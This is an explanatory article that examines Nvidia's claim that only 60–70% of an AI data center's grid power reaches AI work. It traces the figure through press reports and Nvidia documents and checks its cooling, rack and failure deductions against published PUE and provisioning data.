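# Nvidia's claim that as little as 60% of an AI data center's power does AI work

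## What Nvidia said, and the terms needed to read it

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that train and run artificial-intelligence models. Most take their electricity from the public grid through a connection with a fixed limit, and some operators wait years for a connection large enough for the chips they want to install. How much AI work a site gets from each megawatt therefore matters commercially. Nvidia, the American company whose chips do much of the world's AI computing, says that only 60% to 70% of the power a site takes from the grid ends up doing AI work.

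TechRadar reported the claim on 14 October 2026 in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*. Rod Evans, an Nvidia vice president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, made it at an event held by Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment. Evans said at most 70% of the power reaches AI processing. In a one-gigawatt data center, he said, cooling and the distribution and conversion of electricity take 20%, and badly configured racks (the cabinets that hold the computers), failures and restarts take another 10%.

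That is a loss of 30%, which would leave 70%, but the figure in the headline is 60%. The other ten points come from a parenthesis further down, where TechRadar adds that the 30% "can be as high as 40%" without giving a reason. The headline also attributes a full 10% to failures and restarts alone, whereas the article includes the badly configured racks in that 10%. The article doesn't make clear which version is right. Nvidia's own documents from earlier in 2026 clear up most of these discrepancies, but understanding them requires knowing some terms.

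### From the grid to the chip

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity. For buildings of this size it is measured in megawatts (MW), and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). Energy is power summed over time, so a site that draws 100 MW for one hour uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). Drew Baglino, a former Tesla executive whose company is developing equipment to manage power swings, says in Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) that a 1 GW facility may use 1.5 GW for a split second. If the excess lasts a tenth of a second, it adds about 14 kilowatt-hours of energy, half of what an American home uses in a day and a negligible part of the facility's bill. But it is still a 50% power overload, and most equipment cannot take swings of that size.

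The swings come from the way training works. Most AI computation runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do a great many simple calculations at once. Training, the process of building a model, uses very many GPUs on one job in step, so they speed up and slow down together within milliseconds. One failed part can halt the whole job. The run then resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and the GPUs have to repeat whatever they had computed since. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Its output comes in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A breakdown during inference usually reduces capacity for a while but doesn't erase the progress of an entire cluster, so "failures and restarts" are mostly a problem for training.

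A rack is a cabinet of computers called servers. Each of Nvidia's NVL72 racks holds 72 GPUs. An August 2026 post by Nvidia says a conventional design sets aside 125 kilowatts for one NVL72 rack of the GB200 generation, which is about the average draw of a hundred American homes.

The power set aside for a data center can differ from the power it uses. The industry usually rates a data center by its critical IT power, the most its computing equipment could draw. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts typical use at 50–60% of that maximum for cloud computing and above 80% for AI training. The cloud figure is unrelated to Nvidia's 60%, though the numbers are similar, because it compares what the computers draw with the most they could draw. The rest is idle capacity, which produces no heat.

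Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage. Transformers step it down, switchgear and battery-backed supplies pass it on, and it reaches the racks as alternating current, often at 415 volts. Inside the rack, power supplies convert it to direct current at 54 volts. Copper bars carry this to the servers, where more converters bring it down to the roughly one volt a chip runs on. Every conversion gives off some heat. Nvidia, which wants the industry to move to 800-volt direct current, says the traditional chain's end-to-end efficiency is less than 90% in some cases and that each repeated conversion adds another possible point of failure. Because the chain runs through both the building and the rack, a loss along it can be counted against either, depending on where the boundary between them is set.

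Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. In the liquid-cooled design that Nvidia documents for its newest racks, one loop of liquid carries heat from the chips to a heat exchanger, and a second loop carries it towards the outdoors. Dry coolers (large radiators) can release the heat to the outside air if the weather is cool enough. If not, chillers have to help, and their compressors need far more power. Nvidia says a site in Ireland may need chillers only in the hottest part of the year, while a site in Arizona may need them for much of the year. Any single percentage for cooling therefore applies only to a particular climate and season.

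Cooling and the building's side of power delivery make up most of the facility overhead. The power left after this overhead is the IT power, which feeds servers, network and storage. Rack losses are the part of the IT power lost inside the racks before it reaches the chips. A power budget assigns all of a site's grid input (the power it takes, or may take, from the grid) to these uses and losses.

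### The 100 MW power budget

Nvidia published such a budget in the August post, for a site with 100 MW from the grid. Facility overhead takes 20 MW and rack losses take 10 MW. Another 10 MW is unavailable because of failures, restarts and checkpointing. This leaves 60 MW, which Nvidia calls the AI load. Each deduction is a share of the original 100 MW, so the three add up to 40 MW. If each were a share of what the previous step left, 64.8 MW would remain. The budget has no separate line for network or storage, although Nvidia says in the same post that both take power before it reaches a GPU.

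Nvidia had used the same percentages three months earlier in *Increasing Compute Density, Agentic and Physical AI* (2026), a set of slides for the board of ERCOT, the operator of the Texas power grid. ERCOT posted the slides on 22 May. One slide shows a site ten times as large, with 1,000 MW of power. It subtracts about 20% for inefficient facility power and cooling, 10% for "Inefficient Rack Power" and 10% for "Failures, restarts, reliability", which leaves 800, 700 and then 600 MW. The slide labels the result "60-70% for AI Output".

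So Nvidia has two separate items of 10%, and the press report has one.

| | Nvidia, May 2026 | Nvidia, August 2026 | TechRadar, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid input | 1,000 MW | 100 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Cooling and power delivery | 200 MW | 20 MW | 200 MW |
| Racks | 100 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW, together with failures and restarts |
| Failures and restarts | 100 MW | 10 MW | in the line above |
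| Left for AI | 600 MW | 60 MW | 700 MW |

Subtracting the losses up to and including the racks leaves 70%, and subtracting the loss from failures as well leaves 60%. This is the most likely origin of the range on the slide and of the two October figures, "at most 70%" and a loss "as high as 40%". It also means that the headline writer was right to count failures and restarts as a separate 10%. The article combines the rack and failure losses into one item and so stops at 70%. Evans may have put it that way, or somebody may have condensed the remarks afterwards.

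On Nvidia's slide, 700 MW is only a stage on the way to 600 MW. TechRadar's word "maximum" suggests another possible reading, in which 70% describes a well-run site and 60% a poor one, but Nvidia attached no such condition on the slide.

"Badly configured" is also a loose description. The ERCOT slide labels the rack item "Max-P vs MaxLPS". In Nvidia's documentation, MaxP is a GPU's highest power setting, and DSX MaxLPS is Nvidia's set of site designs and power-management software for fitting more GPUs into a fixed power budget. An operator at MaxP reserves the most power each rack could draw, a practice known as static provisioning. Part of that reserve goes unused, but the operator has not necessarily made a mistake. By August, Nvidia was calling the item "rack losses" and treating the unused reserve separately. The figure stayed at 10% even though the description changed, which is hard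 to explain if somebody had measured it under either description.

### How the wording changed

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, complained about wasted power shortly before the company gave the 60% figure. He did so on 16 March 2026, in his keynote at Nvidia's GTC conference, while introducing the DSX line of designs and software to which MaxLPS belongs. In the transcript from Nvidia (2026), Huang says that AI factories (Nvidia's name for AI data centers) waste a lot of power, and then adds, "There's no question in my mind there's a factor of two in here". He gave no percentage in that passage. Recovering all of a 40% loss would raise the useful power from 60 to 100, a factor of 1.67, so a doubling would have to include something else, presumably more output from each watt that already reaches the chips.

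The percentage appears the same month in Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, which states that a gigawatt-size site can lose as much as 40% of its power on the way to the computing equipment. Nvidia attributed the loss to inefficient cooling and overprovisioning, and did not list restarts among the causes. Restarts would hardly fit that wording, because a training run that fails and reloads wastes power that has already reached the computers.

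In mid-July, Nvidia reworded the claim in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, writing that losses to cooling and "rack-level inefficiencies" can mean that only about 60% of the electricity from the grid becomes useful AI work. This version doesn't mention failures either. But Nvidia's May slides and August budget both put the combined losses from cooling, power delivery and racks at 30%, so the causes it named in July would leave 70%. Getting to 60% requires either adding the failures or assuming larger losses in the building and the racks than Nvidia gave in May or August.

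In August, Nvidia gave the full list of causes and described "one representative power-budget view" in which about 60% of a site's power goes to compute for AI output. This made a 40% loss the representative case, whereas in March it had been the most that a site might lose. In October, according to TechRadar, 40% was again the high end and 30% was the ordinary loss. These three claims imply different things about a typical data center, and Nvidia has not explained the changes.

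Nvidia also doesn't name a site where the 60% was measured, a dataset, or a method in any of these texts. "Representative" could mean an average over many customers, a typical design, or a round-number illustration for a slide. The figures look like a round-number illustration, since they are all multiples of ten and are the same for a 100 MW site as for a 1,000 MW one. The 20% may be better supported than the rest. In the March post, Nvidia gave its Blackwell systems a PUE (total site power divided by IT power) of about 1.25, and at 1.25 exactly 20% of the grid input goes to something other than IT equipment. However, that PUE is a general figure for a product generation, not a measurement from a named building. Nvidia's posts give no similar figure for the other two deductions.

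### Where Evans said it

TechRadar doesn't give the city or date of the event, calling it only Vertiv's "recent annual EMEA event" (Europe, the Middle East and Africa). It was probably Vertiv Week in Zagreb. Faouzi's *Vertiv Week 2026* (2026) gives the dates as 21 to 25 September and describes a conference for media and analysts from the 22nd to the 24th, with Nvidia taking part. El Español's *Dentro de la fábrica de Zagreb donde se construye la nueva generación* (2026) describes a busload of journalists from Europe and the Middle East visiting the Vertiv factory at Rugvica, about 20 kilometers from Zagreb. Kathy Gibson, who reported from Vertiv Week for the South African site IT-Online, heard Evans speak there. The host, speaker, region and season all match, but the identification remains an inference because Evans could have addressed another Vertiv audience that autumn.

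Gibson's first-hand account of Evans's talk does not include the 60% or 70% figures. According to Gibson, Evans talked about the growth of AI, the falling cost of tokens and the need for modular construction. Evans also described AI infrastructure as five layers with energy at the bottom, and the ERCOT presentation has the same image near its start, under the title "AI is Five Layer Cake". Evans may have been using a similar deck, with the same power budget a few slides later. The shared image is weak evidence of this, because Huang also used it in the March keynote and it is plainly a standard part of Nvidia's presentations.

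The Argentine news site Infobae also ran the story on 14 October. It gives the same percentages and quotations, including Evans's aside that a contract for 100 MW yields 93 "with a bit of luck", and combines the same two items into a single 10%. It adds no independent information about the press conference, so it does not corroborate the other article. Both probably draw on the same account. The evidence that Evans said this is therefore weak, but that hardly affects the attribution to Nvidia, because the company had presented the same numbers to the ERCOT board in May and published them on its own website in August.

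### Who sells the remedy

Nvidia and Vertiv both make money from reducing these losses. Vertiv builds the power and cooling equipment that accounts for much of the facility overhead, and its March 2026 press release about its work on Nvidia's designs offered customers "better output per watt". In an interview published as *DCD AI Week 2026*, Vertiv advises maximizing the power that reaches the chip and becomes tokens, and says PUE is no longer a sufficient measure. That view is reasonable, but it also serves Vertiv's interest in selling everything from the grid connection to the rack. Nvidia immediately follows its July sentence about the 60% with a pitch for MaxLPS, which it says "closes that gap" and lets operators run up to 40% more GPUs on the same power.

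Nvidia's number could still be right. The company designs the racks, works with the operators of many large sites, and may well have better data than anyone outside it. But it also has an incentive to report a large loss, because a larger loss means a larger market for products that reduce it. Nvidia offers something to reduce every loss in its power budget. An October 2026 press release from the company covers liquid-cooling designs for the building, MaxLPS for the racks, and DSX OS, a software package meant to improve the health and resilience of the machines. The rack loss is itself defined using MaxLPS. The May slide gives it as "Max-P vs MaxLPS", the difference between the GPUs' highest power setting and Nvidia's own system. By that definition, a site already running MaxLPS would have no rack loss, however much heat its power supplies gave off.

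## Deciding what the 60% is a share of

A power supply can turn a megawatt into heat, and an operator can reserve a megawatt for racks that never draw it. Both leave less power for AI, but the reserved megawatt uses no electricity. Nvidia has described its 10 MW rack item both ways, and the 60% as a whole is similarly ambiguous. It could be a share of the power a data center draws or of its total power capacity. A reader has to know which total Nvidia used before comparing the 60% with any measurement.

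### Four totals

A site's contracted capacity is the most power that its agreement with the grid company allows it to take. Its delivered capacity is the most it can get at a particular moment, which may be less. Planners divide the capacity among cooling, racks and other equipment, and the part they assign to racks is the reserved capacity. All three are limits, expressed in megawatts, and a site can stay far below any of them. The meter records the energy consumed over a year, in megawatt-hours. A 100 MW site running at its limit all year would consume 876,000 MWh.

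TechRadar's headline presents the 60% as a share of power consumed, and the article refers to electricity drawn from the grid. In the August post, Nvidia instead used planning terms, which describe how a capacity is divided up. It described about 60% of site power as "allocated" to compute, 10 MW as "unavailable" for AI because of failures, and the last 60 MW as "available for AI load". But Nvidia wasn't consistent about which capacity it meant, writing "delivered site power" in one paragraph and "grid input" in another.

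The difference matters for conclusions about electricity use. If a site's power supplies turned 10 MW into heat all year, the operator would pay for 87,600 MWh, and power stations would have to generate it, with any resulting emissions. Keeping 10 MW in reserve would add nothing to the site's consumption.

The reserve still costs money because somebody had to build transformers and switchgear for it. Another customer may also be waiting for that share of the grid. In *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer* (2007), the Google engineers Fan, Weber and Barroso put typical construction costs at $10 to $20 per watt of computing capacity, and the electricity to supply one watt at about $0.80 a year. They calculated that even a site running at 85% of capacity would cost more to build than to power for ten years. Those prices are old, but construction still seems to cost more than electricity.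 In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), an account of a Meta site, the company's engineers Ardestani, Piga and colleagues write that spending on data centers and chips far exceeds the electricity bill.

The remedies also have opposite effects on electricity use. Better power supplies would let a site do the same work with less electricity, while adding GPUs to draw on an unused reserve would raise the site's consumption. Nvidia's stated aim is to run more GPUs on the same grid connection, though someone who took the headline literally might expect a fix to save up to 40% of AI's electricity.

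### Multiplying the losses

Nvidia's deductions are all shares of the original 100 MW, but most measurements of data centers start somewhere else. A study of power supplies measures what goes into the rack, and a study of failed training runs starts from the time for which an operator had the chips. To use such measurements, one has to turn Nvidia's subtraction into a multiplication:

share for AI = (1/PUE) × (1 − rack loss) × (1 − failure loss)

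Here 1/PUE is the share of the data center's power that reaches the computers. The rack loss is a share of the power that enters the racks, and the failure loss is a share of the power that reaches the chips.

In Nvidia's budget, 80 MW of the 100 MW reaches the computers (a PUE of 1.25), so the first factor is 0.80. The racks lose 10 of those 80 MW, or 12.5%, so the second factor is 0.875. Failures waste 10 of the remaining 70 MW, or 14.3%, so the third factor is 0.857. The product, 0.80 × 0.875 × 0.857, is 0.60.

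The two losses that Nvidia gives as 10% are therefore claims of 12.5% and 14.3% when each is measured as a share of the power left after earlier losses. If an operator's records showed that chips lost exactly 10% of their time to failures, that would be a smaller loss than Nvidia claims, even though the percentages match, and the share of power doing AI work would be 63%.

The rack and failure factors multiply to exactly 0.75, so under Nvidia's assumptions the share for AI is 0.75 divided by the PUE. That share would be 68% at a site with a PUE of 1.1, and it could not exceed 75% even with no facility overhead.

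Nvidia staff also use percentages that leave out the later losses in this chain. In Vertiv's *Powering the AI revolution accelerating the next era of compute*, the Nvidia engineer Wade Vincent describes a 10 MW site that gets 7 MW to its IT equipment, and talks of raising that to 8 or even 9.5 MW. This 70% is the share of site power that reaches IT equipment, before any losses in the racks or from failures. It is equivalent to a PUE of 1.43, and applying Nvidia's other two factors would leave only about 53% for AI. The 70% that TechRadar reported is a different measure, because it already includes a loss in the racks.

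The multiplication works for either capacity or energy, provided that all the factors refer to the same one. Nvidia's budget has trouble meeting this condition, as its 20 MW for the building shows. Engineers size cooling for the hottest hour, and Nvidia notes that many sites need far less chiller power under typical conditions. Ardestani and colleagues plotted the daily peak in cooling power behind one of Meta's switchboards over the first ten months of 2025. The peak rose in the northern summer and could briefly exceed what the planners had allowed. So 20 MW may be about right for a July afternoon but too high as an average for the year.

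The failure item is even odder, because a crashed training run loses the operator time but doesn't shrink the grid connection. A loss of 14.3% over a year is 52 days. Nvidia's "10 MW" makes sense only as an average over a long period, yet it is in the same column as a cooling allocation that may describe a single hot hour.

How much this matters depends on how much power the site draws. If everything in the budget is electricity drawn from the grid, including the power that chips use while they wait or repeat work, AI gets 60% of consumption, as in the headline. If the rack item is instead unused reserve, as the label on Nvidia's May slide suggests, the site consumes 90 MW, and AI's 60 MW is two thirds of that. If the chips also drew nothing during failures, consumption would be 80 MW and AI's share would be 75%. That case is an extreme, because servers draw power even when idle and a run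 that repeats lost work uses as much as one that advances. The budget is therefore consistent with any figure between 60% and 75% of the electricity consumed, and Nvidia's published wording doesn't settle which is right.

### The 93 MW remark

TechRadar also quotes Evans as saying that a customer signs for 100 MW "but you never actually get that". With luck, the customer gets 93 MW, and "at certain times of the day, even less". The article doesn't explain the missing 7 MW, and Nvidia's power budget doesn't include it.

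Nvidia already includes power distribution in the 20 MW for the building, so counting losses in the site's own transformers and backup supplies here would count them twice.

Caution is another possible explanation. Fan and colleagues describe how a customer who overloads shared equipment can face steep penalties, so customers and site operators both keep the load well below the real limit. Modern sites keep a margin too. Ardestani and colleagues report that software at Meta's site starts to slow the GPUs when a piece of power equipment approaches 97% of its limit. That margin would account for 3 of the 7 MW.

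Uneven layout could account for the rest, or for all of it. Meta found that it couldn't use 5–10% of its power because some switchboards supplied more equipment than others. Its plan for the 150 MW site also includes a 10 MW line item called "Region Turn-up Power", which is 6.7% of the total and close to Evans's 7%. Ardestani and colleagues don't define the term, and the resemblance may be chance.

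These explanations don't quite fit Evans's wording. In all of them the grid supplies the power and the site fails to use it, but Evans said that the customer never gets it. A limit imposed by the grid would fit better, especially with the phrase about times of day. Nvidia mentions that grid events, maintenance and emergencies can change the power available to a site. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes an AI cluster that cut its draw on cue to offset a "TV pickup", the jump in demand when television viewers put their kettles on together. Its controller used readings from the GPUs and from meters on the racks to predict how each change in the computing work would alter the cluster's power, and adjusted the work to meet a target. A site that had agreed to make such cuts would have less power than it contracted for at certain hours. It is a guess whether Evans had that in mind.

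The remark affects the 60% only slightly. If Nvidia means 60% of delivered power, a site that contracts for 100 MW and receives 93 MW has about 56 MW for AI work. If Nvidia means 60% of contracted power, its three deductions must already include the 7 MW that the site doesn't receive.

Capacity that developers have only announced or requested is larger still, and it is the wrong total to use. In *Today's data centre build-out dwarfs previous infrastructure investments*, Gibson (2026) reports that Evans said in Zagreb that, because of delays, only about a quarter of the data center capacity planned in the United States will come online. Dividing the power used for AI work by planned capacity would give a very low percentage for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

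### Reserved power that no rack draws

Operators who use static provisioning reserve each rack's maximum draw to avoid tripping circuit breakers. According to Ardestani and colleagues, a panel feeding a group of racks may tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes but trips within 60 seconds at 40%. A main switchboard, which feeds far more equipment, may trip within 60 seconds at only 15%. If the reserves add up to no more than the breaker's limit, the racks can't trip it even if they all draw their maximum at once.

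This safety leaves some power stranded, meaning that it is reserved for one rack and no other rack may use it. In Nvidia's example, static provisioning strands 170 kW of a 540 kW budget, or 31%. The example appears to involve four racks, because Nvidia gives 136 kW as the conventional reserve for one NVL72 rack of its new Vera Rubin generation, and four of those make 544 kW. If so, each rack draws about 92 kW, and a fifth would fit into the stranded 170 kW, which agrees with Nvidia's statement that recovering this power makes room for one more rack.

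Stranded power depends on the power reserved for a rack as much as on the power the rack draws. The August post uses a reserve of 136 kW for a Vera Rubin rack, but Nvidia's documentation for MaxLPS uses 227 kW, the rack's rating at the highest GPU power setting. A rack that drew a steady 100 kW would strand 36 kW against the lower figure and 127 kW against the higher one. According to the documentation, such a rating "is not a prediction of observed workload power". A vendor can make stranded power look large by choosing a high reserve, so any such percentage should be given with its baseline.

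Nvidia counts stranded power separately from the three deductions that lead to 60 MW, so part of the budget's "AI load" is a reserve, and a site can have 60 MW available for AI without using all of it. Combining Nvidia's two examples shows how much the totals can differ. Suppose the racks draw an average of 69% of the 80 MW that gets through the building, as in the 540 kW example. They then draw 55 MW, and rack and failure losses leave 41 MW doing AI work. If the building's overhead falls in proportion to the load, the site takes 68.5 MW from the grid.

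| Total for the same site | Amount | Share doing AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted capacity | 100 MW | 41% |
| Delivered capacity, using Evans's figure | 93 MW | 44% |
| Capacity reserved for IT equipment | 80 MW | 51% |
| Energy consumed in a year | 600,000 MWh (68.5 MW on average) | 60% |

The final figure depends on the overhead falling with the load. Fan and colleagues considered that a fair approximation for modern, well-designed sites, but noted that cooling in older ones can draw about the same power regardless of the computers' load. If the overhead stayed at 20 MW, 55% of the energy consumed would go to AI.

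### How far draw falls below the reserve

Nvidia's 31% is an illustration, so it needs checking against real equipment. Engineers have long known that servers draw less power than their labels suggest. Fan, Weber and Barroso added up the maximum power of the parts in an ordinary 2007 server and got 213 watts, or 251 watts with power supply losses. The most demanding programs they had raised its draw to only 145 watts, less than 60% of the 251 watts.

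They then spent about six months tracking three clusters of roughly 5,000 Google servers, one each for web search, Gmail and large batch jobs, and a whole data center running a mix of work. Few sites had enough power meters, so they estimated each server's draw from how busy its processor was and checked the estimates against meters on groups of a few hundred servers. The error stayed below 1%, apart from a constant offset that came mostly from network switches. In the well-tuned clusters, the highest power the servers reached together was 7–16% below the sum of their individual peaks. In whole data centers, the gap was almost 40%. The individual peaks were measured, like the 145 watts, and the gap would have been wider if they had used the ratings on the labels instead.

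Some of the causes they list can arise even with careful planning. Owners fill a new building gradually, and the machines are rarely all busy at once. Servers also don't always divide evenly into a circuit's capacity. For example, a 2.5 kW circuit can power four 520-watt servers, but the remaining 17% of its capacity is too little for a fifth.

AI training loads a machine much more heavily and steadily than the searches and email that Google's servers handled in 2007, which narrows the gap between rated and actual power but doesn't close it. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs while it trained an image classifier and a language model. With the GPUs almost fully busy, the server peaked at about 8.4 kW, 18% below its rated 10.2 kW. *Empirically-Calibrated H100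 Node Power Models* (2025) points out that many published estimates of AI's electricity use multiply the rated maximum by the hours a training run took. For this server, that method would overstate the energy by at least 21%, because it counts power held in reserve as power used, much as the headline does.

Inference leaves more power unused than training does. Microsoft's POLCA project, which studied power use in clusters running language models, found that peak draw was only about 3% below the rated maximum in training but about 21% below it in inference, as summarized in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026). In training, thousands of GPUs peak together, while inference servers answer separate requests, so one server's peak tends to coincide with another's lull. The POLCA researchers concluded that an inference cluster could run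 about 30% more servers on the same power if software occasionally slowed some of them down. That is plausible, because the 21% gap alone would power about 27% more.

The 3% gap for training is probably smaller than the 18% that Latif and colleagues measured because the two figures use different baselines. Vercellino and colleagues define the gap in POLCA relative to the processors' rating, while Latif and colleagues compared a whole server with the manufacturer's label, which covers everything in the box. *Lit Silicon* (2025) supports the smaller figure, describing training as using nearly all the power that operators provision for it. An operator who already reserves less power than the label states will find that training uses nearly all of the reserve.

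Meta did this at the 150 MW site that Ardestani and colleagues describe, which holds about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. This is the most useful recent case because it covers a large, current AI site from planning to daily operation, and because Meta buys this equipment rather than selling it. One of Meta's racks, with 36 GPUs, could draw 72.1 kW if every part ran at its maximum. Meta reserved 49.2 kW, 32% less. Its planners reached that figure by limiting each GPU to 960 watts instead of the possible 1,200, using realistic loads for the other parts, and assuming that the parts would not all peak together. Meta therefore avoided a gap about as large as the one in Nvidia's example before it installed any racks.

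Uneven layout kept the remaining 5–10% from being used. The site has dozens of main switchboards, each with a limit of about 3 MW. More than half had at least 160 kW to spare, but 13% had less than 50 kW. A large training job runs at the speed of its slowest GPU, so the fullest switchboards limited the power setting for all the others. Meta could move some of the supporting equipment, but moving the GPU racks was impractical because it would have meant re-laying much of the optical fiber.

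Some of the apparent draw was also measurement error. Meta's engineers compared the readings from the racks' power supplies with those from an oscilloscope and from sensors on the panels upstream, and found that the power supplies reported more power than the racks were using. After correcting for this and testing the racks under load, they raised the GPU limit from 960 to 1,020 watts, which made the expected work 2–3% faster.

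Meta planned the site around the most power-hungry kind of training, so its 5–10% is a poor guide to inference. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) simulates an inference site with 240 servers over one day, using a record of real requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud and an assumed PUE of 1.3. The most cautious of four planning methods gives a constant 1.19 MW. The lowest estimate peaks at 0.75 MW during an afternoon surge and averages 0.63 MW, because the servers are close to idle at night. At that average, an operator who reserved 1.19 MW would use 53% of it. These figures come from one modeled day, and the peak would be higher if requests reached all the racks at the same time.

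These results make Nvidia's 31% believable for an inference site with static provisioning, but much too high for a training site run like Meta's. Inference is also growing, and Evans expects it to make up about 60% of AI data center work by 2030, according to Gibson. Outsiders can't yet determine the industry-wide gap because the largest operators rarely disclose their loads. Vercellino and colleagues also note that companies that rent out data center space often can't see how much power each rack or server uses.

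## Measuring what cooling and power delivery take in the building

The 20 MW for the building is the easiest of Nvidia's deductions to check, because operators have measured this loss for almost two decades. They use power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total site power to IT power, which an industry group called the Green Grid introduced in 2007. One set of meters measures all the power that enters the site, and another measures only the power that goes to the IT equipment. In the layout described in *Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) Methodology* (2024), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the site total includes power for the cooling system and the backup generators' auxiliary equipment. AWS calculates the ratio every minute, but companies mostly publish annual averages.

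The international standard lets operators place the second set of meters at the output of the battery-backed supplies, at the units that distribute power to the racks, or at the input of the IT equipment. AWS meets the middle level, which is metering at the distribution units. The closer the meters are to the battery-backed supplies, the more of the building's wiring losses count as IT power, and the better the PUE looks. Even metering at the equipment's input counts the power lost in the servers' own power supplies and used by their fans as IT power.

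Since 1/PUE is the share of the power that reaches the computers, the rest is overhead:

overhead share = 1 − 1/PUE

Nvidia gives a ratio of total power to IT power of 1.25 for Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200 racks. That matches the 20% overhead in the budget. Reading 1.25 as "25% overhead" overstates the loss, because the 0.25 is a share of the IT power. For Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, Nvidia gives 1.1, an overhead of 9.1%, which would leave 91 MW of every 100 for the computers instead of 80. Nvidia published both ratios in March 2026. In its August post, it promotes Vera Rubin sites but still deducts 20% in the power budget, without explaining why.

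### Where the power goes

The electrical losses start at the transformers. Their windings heat up as current flows, and their iron cores lose some energy whenever they are switched on, even when the site is using little power. Many battery-backed supplies then convert alternating current to direct current and back again, which keeps the computers running without interruption if the grid fails. Both conversions give off heat, as do the cables and switchgear. Nvidia proposes converting the grid's 13,800-volt supply straight to 800-volt direct current at the edge of the data center. Nvidia says this would improve end-to-end efficiency by up to 5%, though part of that gain would come from removing converters inside the racks.

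Cooling takes power in several places. Pumps push liquid around the loops, and fans blow outdoor air through the dry coolers. More fans circulate air in the rooms for equipment that still relies on it. Cooling towers get rid of heat by evaporating water, which needs relatively little electricity. Chillers need much more because, like refrigerators, they use a compressor to squeeze a refrigerant until it is hotter than the air outside, so that heat can flow out of it. The power a site uses for cooling depends largely on how hard its compressors work and for how many hours.

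Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin racks to take in liquid at 45°C so that dry coolers can cool them with less help from compressors. Heat flows by itself only from something warmer to something cooler, so a dry cooler can't bring liquid below the temperature of the air around it. The heat also has to pass from the rack's loop to the building's loop and then to the air, and each step needs a difference in temperature. If each difference is 5°C, dry coolers alone can supply 45°C liquid until the outdoor air reaches 35°C. If the racks needed liquid at 20°C, the limit would be 10°C, and in most places compressors would have to help for much of the year.

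Nvidia expects a data center in Arizona to need extra cooling for much more of the year than one in Ireland, because summer afternoons in Phoenix regularly pass 40°C.

Data centers that cool with warm liquid still need cold air. About a fifth of the capacity in a Blackwell system is air-cooled. Vera Rubin racks use only liquid, but Nvidia's site design keeps a separate, colder loop for air handlers and supporting equipment. Operators also tend to run the liquid colder than the racks require. This gives them some margin, because a large AI job can change its heat output quickly and the usual controllers react only after a temperature has changed. Nvidia acknowledges that this margin wastes cooling power.

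### What operators report

The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data center operators, conducts the longest-running survey of PUE. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52 from 644 responses, which means that 34% of a facility's power goes to overhead. The average has barely changed in seven years.

Nvidia's 20% compares well with that, but few of the surveyed sites resemble the ones Nvidia is talking about. More than a quarter of the respondents work in data centers over 15 years old. The most common rack draws 4 or 5 kW, while a conventional design sets aside 125 kW for a GB200 rack. Only about one respondent in seven has any rack above 50 kW. The average also gives a small server room the same weight as a huge campus. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives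 larger sites proportionally more weight, which lowers the average to 1.36. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's large IT systems, also gives 1.36 as the EU average.

Large companies that run their own data centers use a much smaller share of their power for cooling and power delivery. The most recent figures are in Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025), Amazon's *AWS Cloud* and Microsoft's page on energy and water efficiency. For comparison, Equinix's *Environmental initiatives* covers a company that rents out data center space. The last column of the table shows the share of power doing AI work if Nvidia is right about racks and failures, which is 0.75 divided by the PUE, as derived in the previous section.

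| Sites and period | PUE | Overhead share | Share left for AI, on Nvidia's other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime survey, 2026, average per facility | 1.52 | 34% | 49% |
| Uptime survey, 2026, respondents' largest sites | 1.45 | 31% | 52% |
| Equinix, 2025 | 1.37 | 27% | 55% |
| Uptime survey, 2026, weighted by capacity | 1.36 | 26% | 55% |
| EU average, from eu-LISA | 1.36 | 26% | 55% |
| Nvidia's figure for Blackwell | 1.25 | 20% | 60% |
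| Microsoft, July 2024 to June 2025 | 1.17 | 15% | 64% |
| Amazon, 2025 | 1.14 | 12% | 66% |
| Nvidia's figure for Vera Rubin | 1.10 | 9% | 68% |
| Google, twelve months to early 2026 | 1.09 | 8% | 69% |
| Meta, 2024 | 1.08 | 7% | 69% |

An overhead of 20% of the building's power for cooling and power delivery is good for an ordinary data center, fairly normal for a large new one, and poor for Google or Meta, whose overhead is less than half that. Donnellan and colleagues write that recent builds routinely reach a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or better where the design and climate allow, and 1.3 is an overhead of 23%. Amazon quotes an estimate by the market research firm International Data Corporation that public cloud providers average 1.25, which is equivalent to Nvidia's 20%.

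The one-gigawatt data center Evans was talking about would be new, and its owner could afford careful engineering, so the big companies' results are a fairer comparison than the survey average. But *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper that Amazon funded, points out that a company that controls both its servers and its buildings can design them as one system. A landlord has to provide cooling for whatever equipment the tenants bring. An AI company in a rented hall could easily lose 20% of its power even if Google, with the same chips, would lose 8%.

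Meta's 7% covers both cooling and the building's electrical losses, so the electrical losses alone must be below 7%. If a Blackwell site's electrical equipment is about as efficient as Meta's, cooling accounts for at least 12 or 13 of Nvidia's 20 MW. Warmer liquid can reduce the power used for cooling, which makes Nvidia's claim of 1.1 for Vera Rubin believable.

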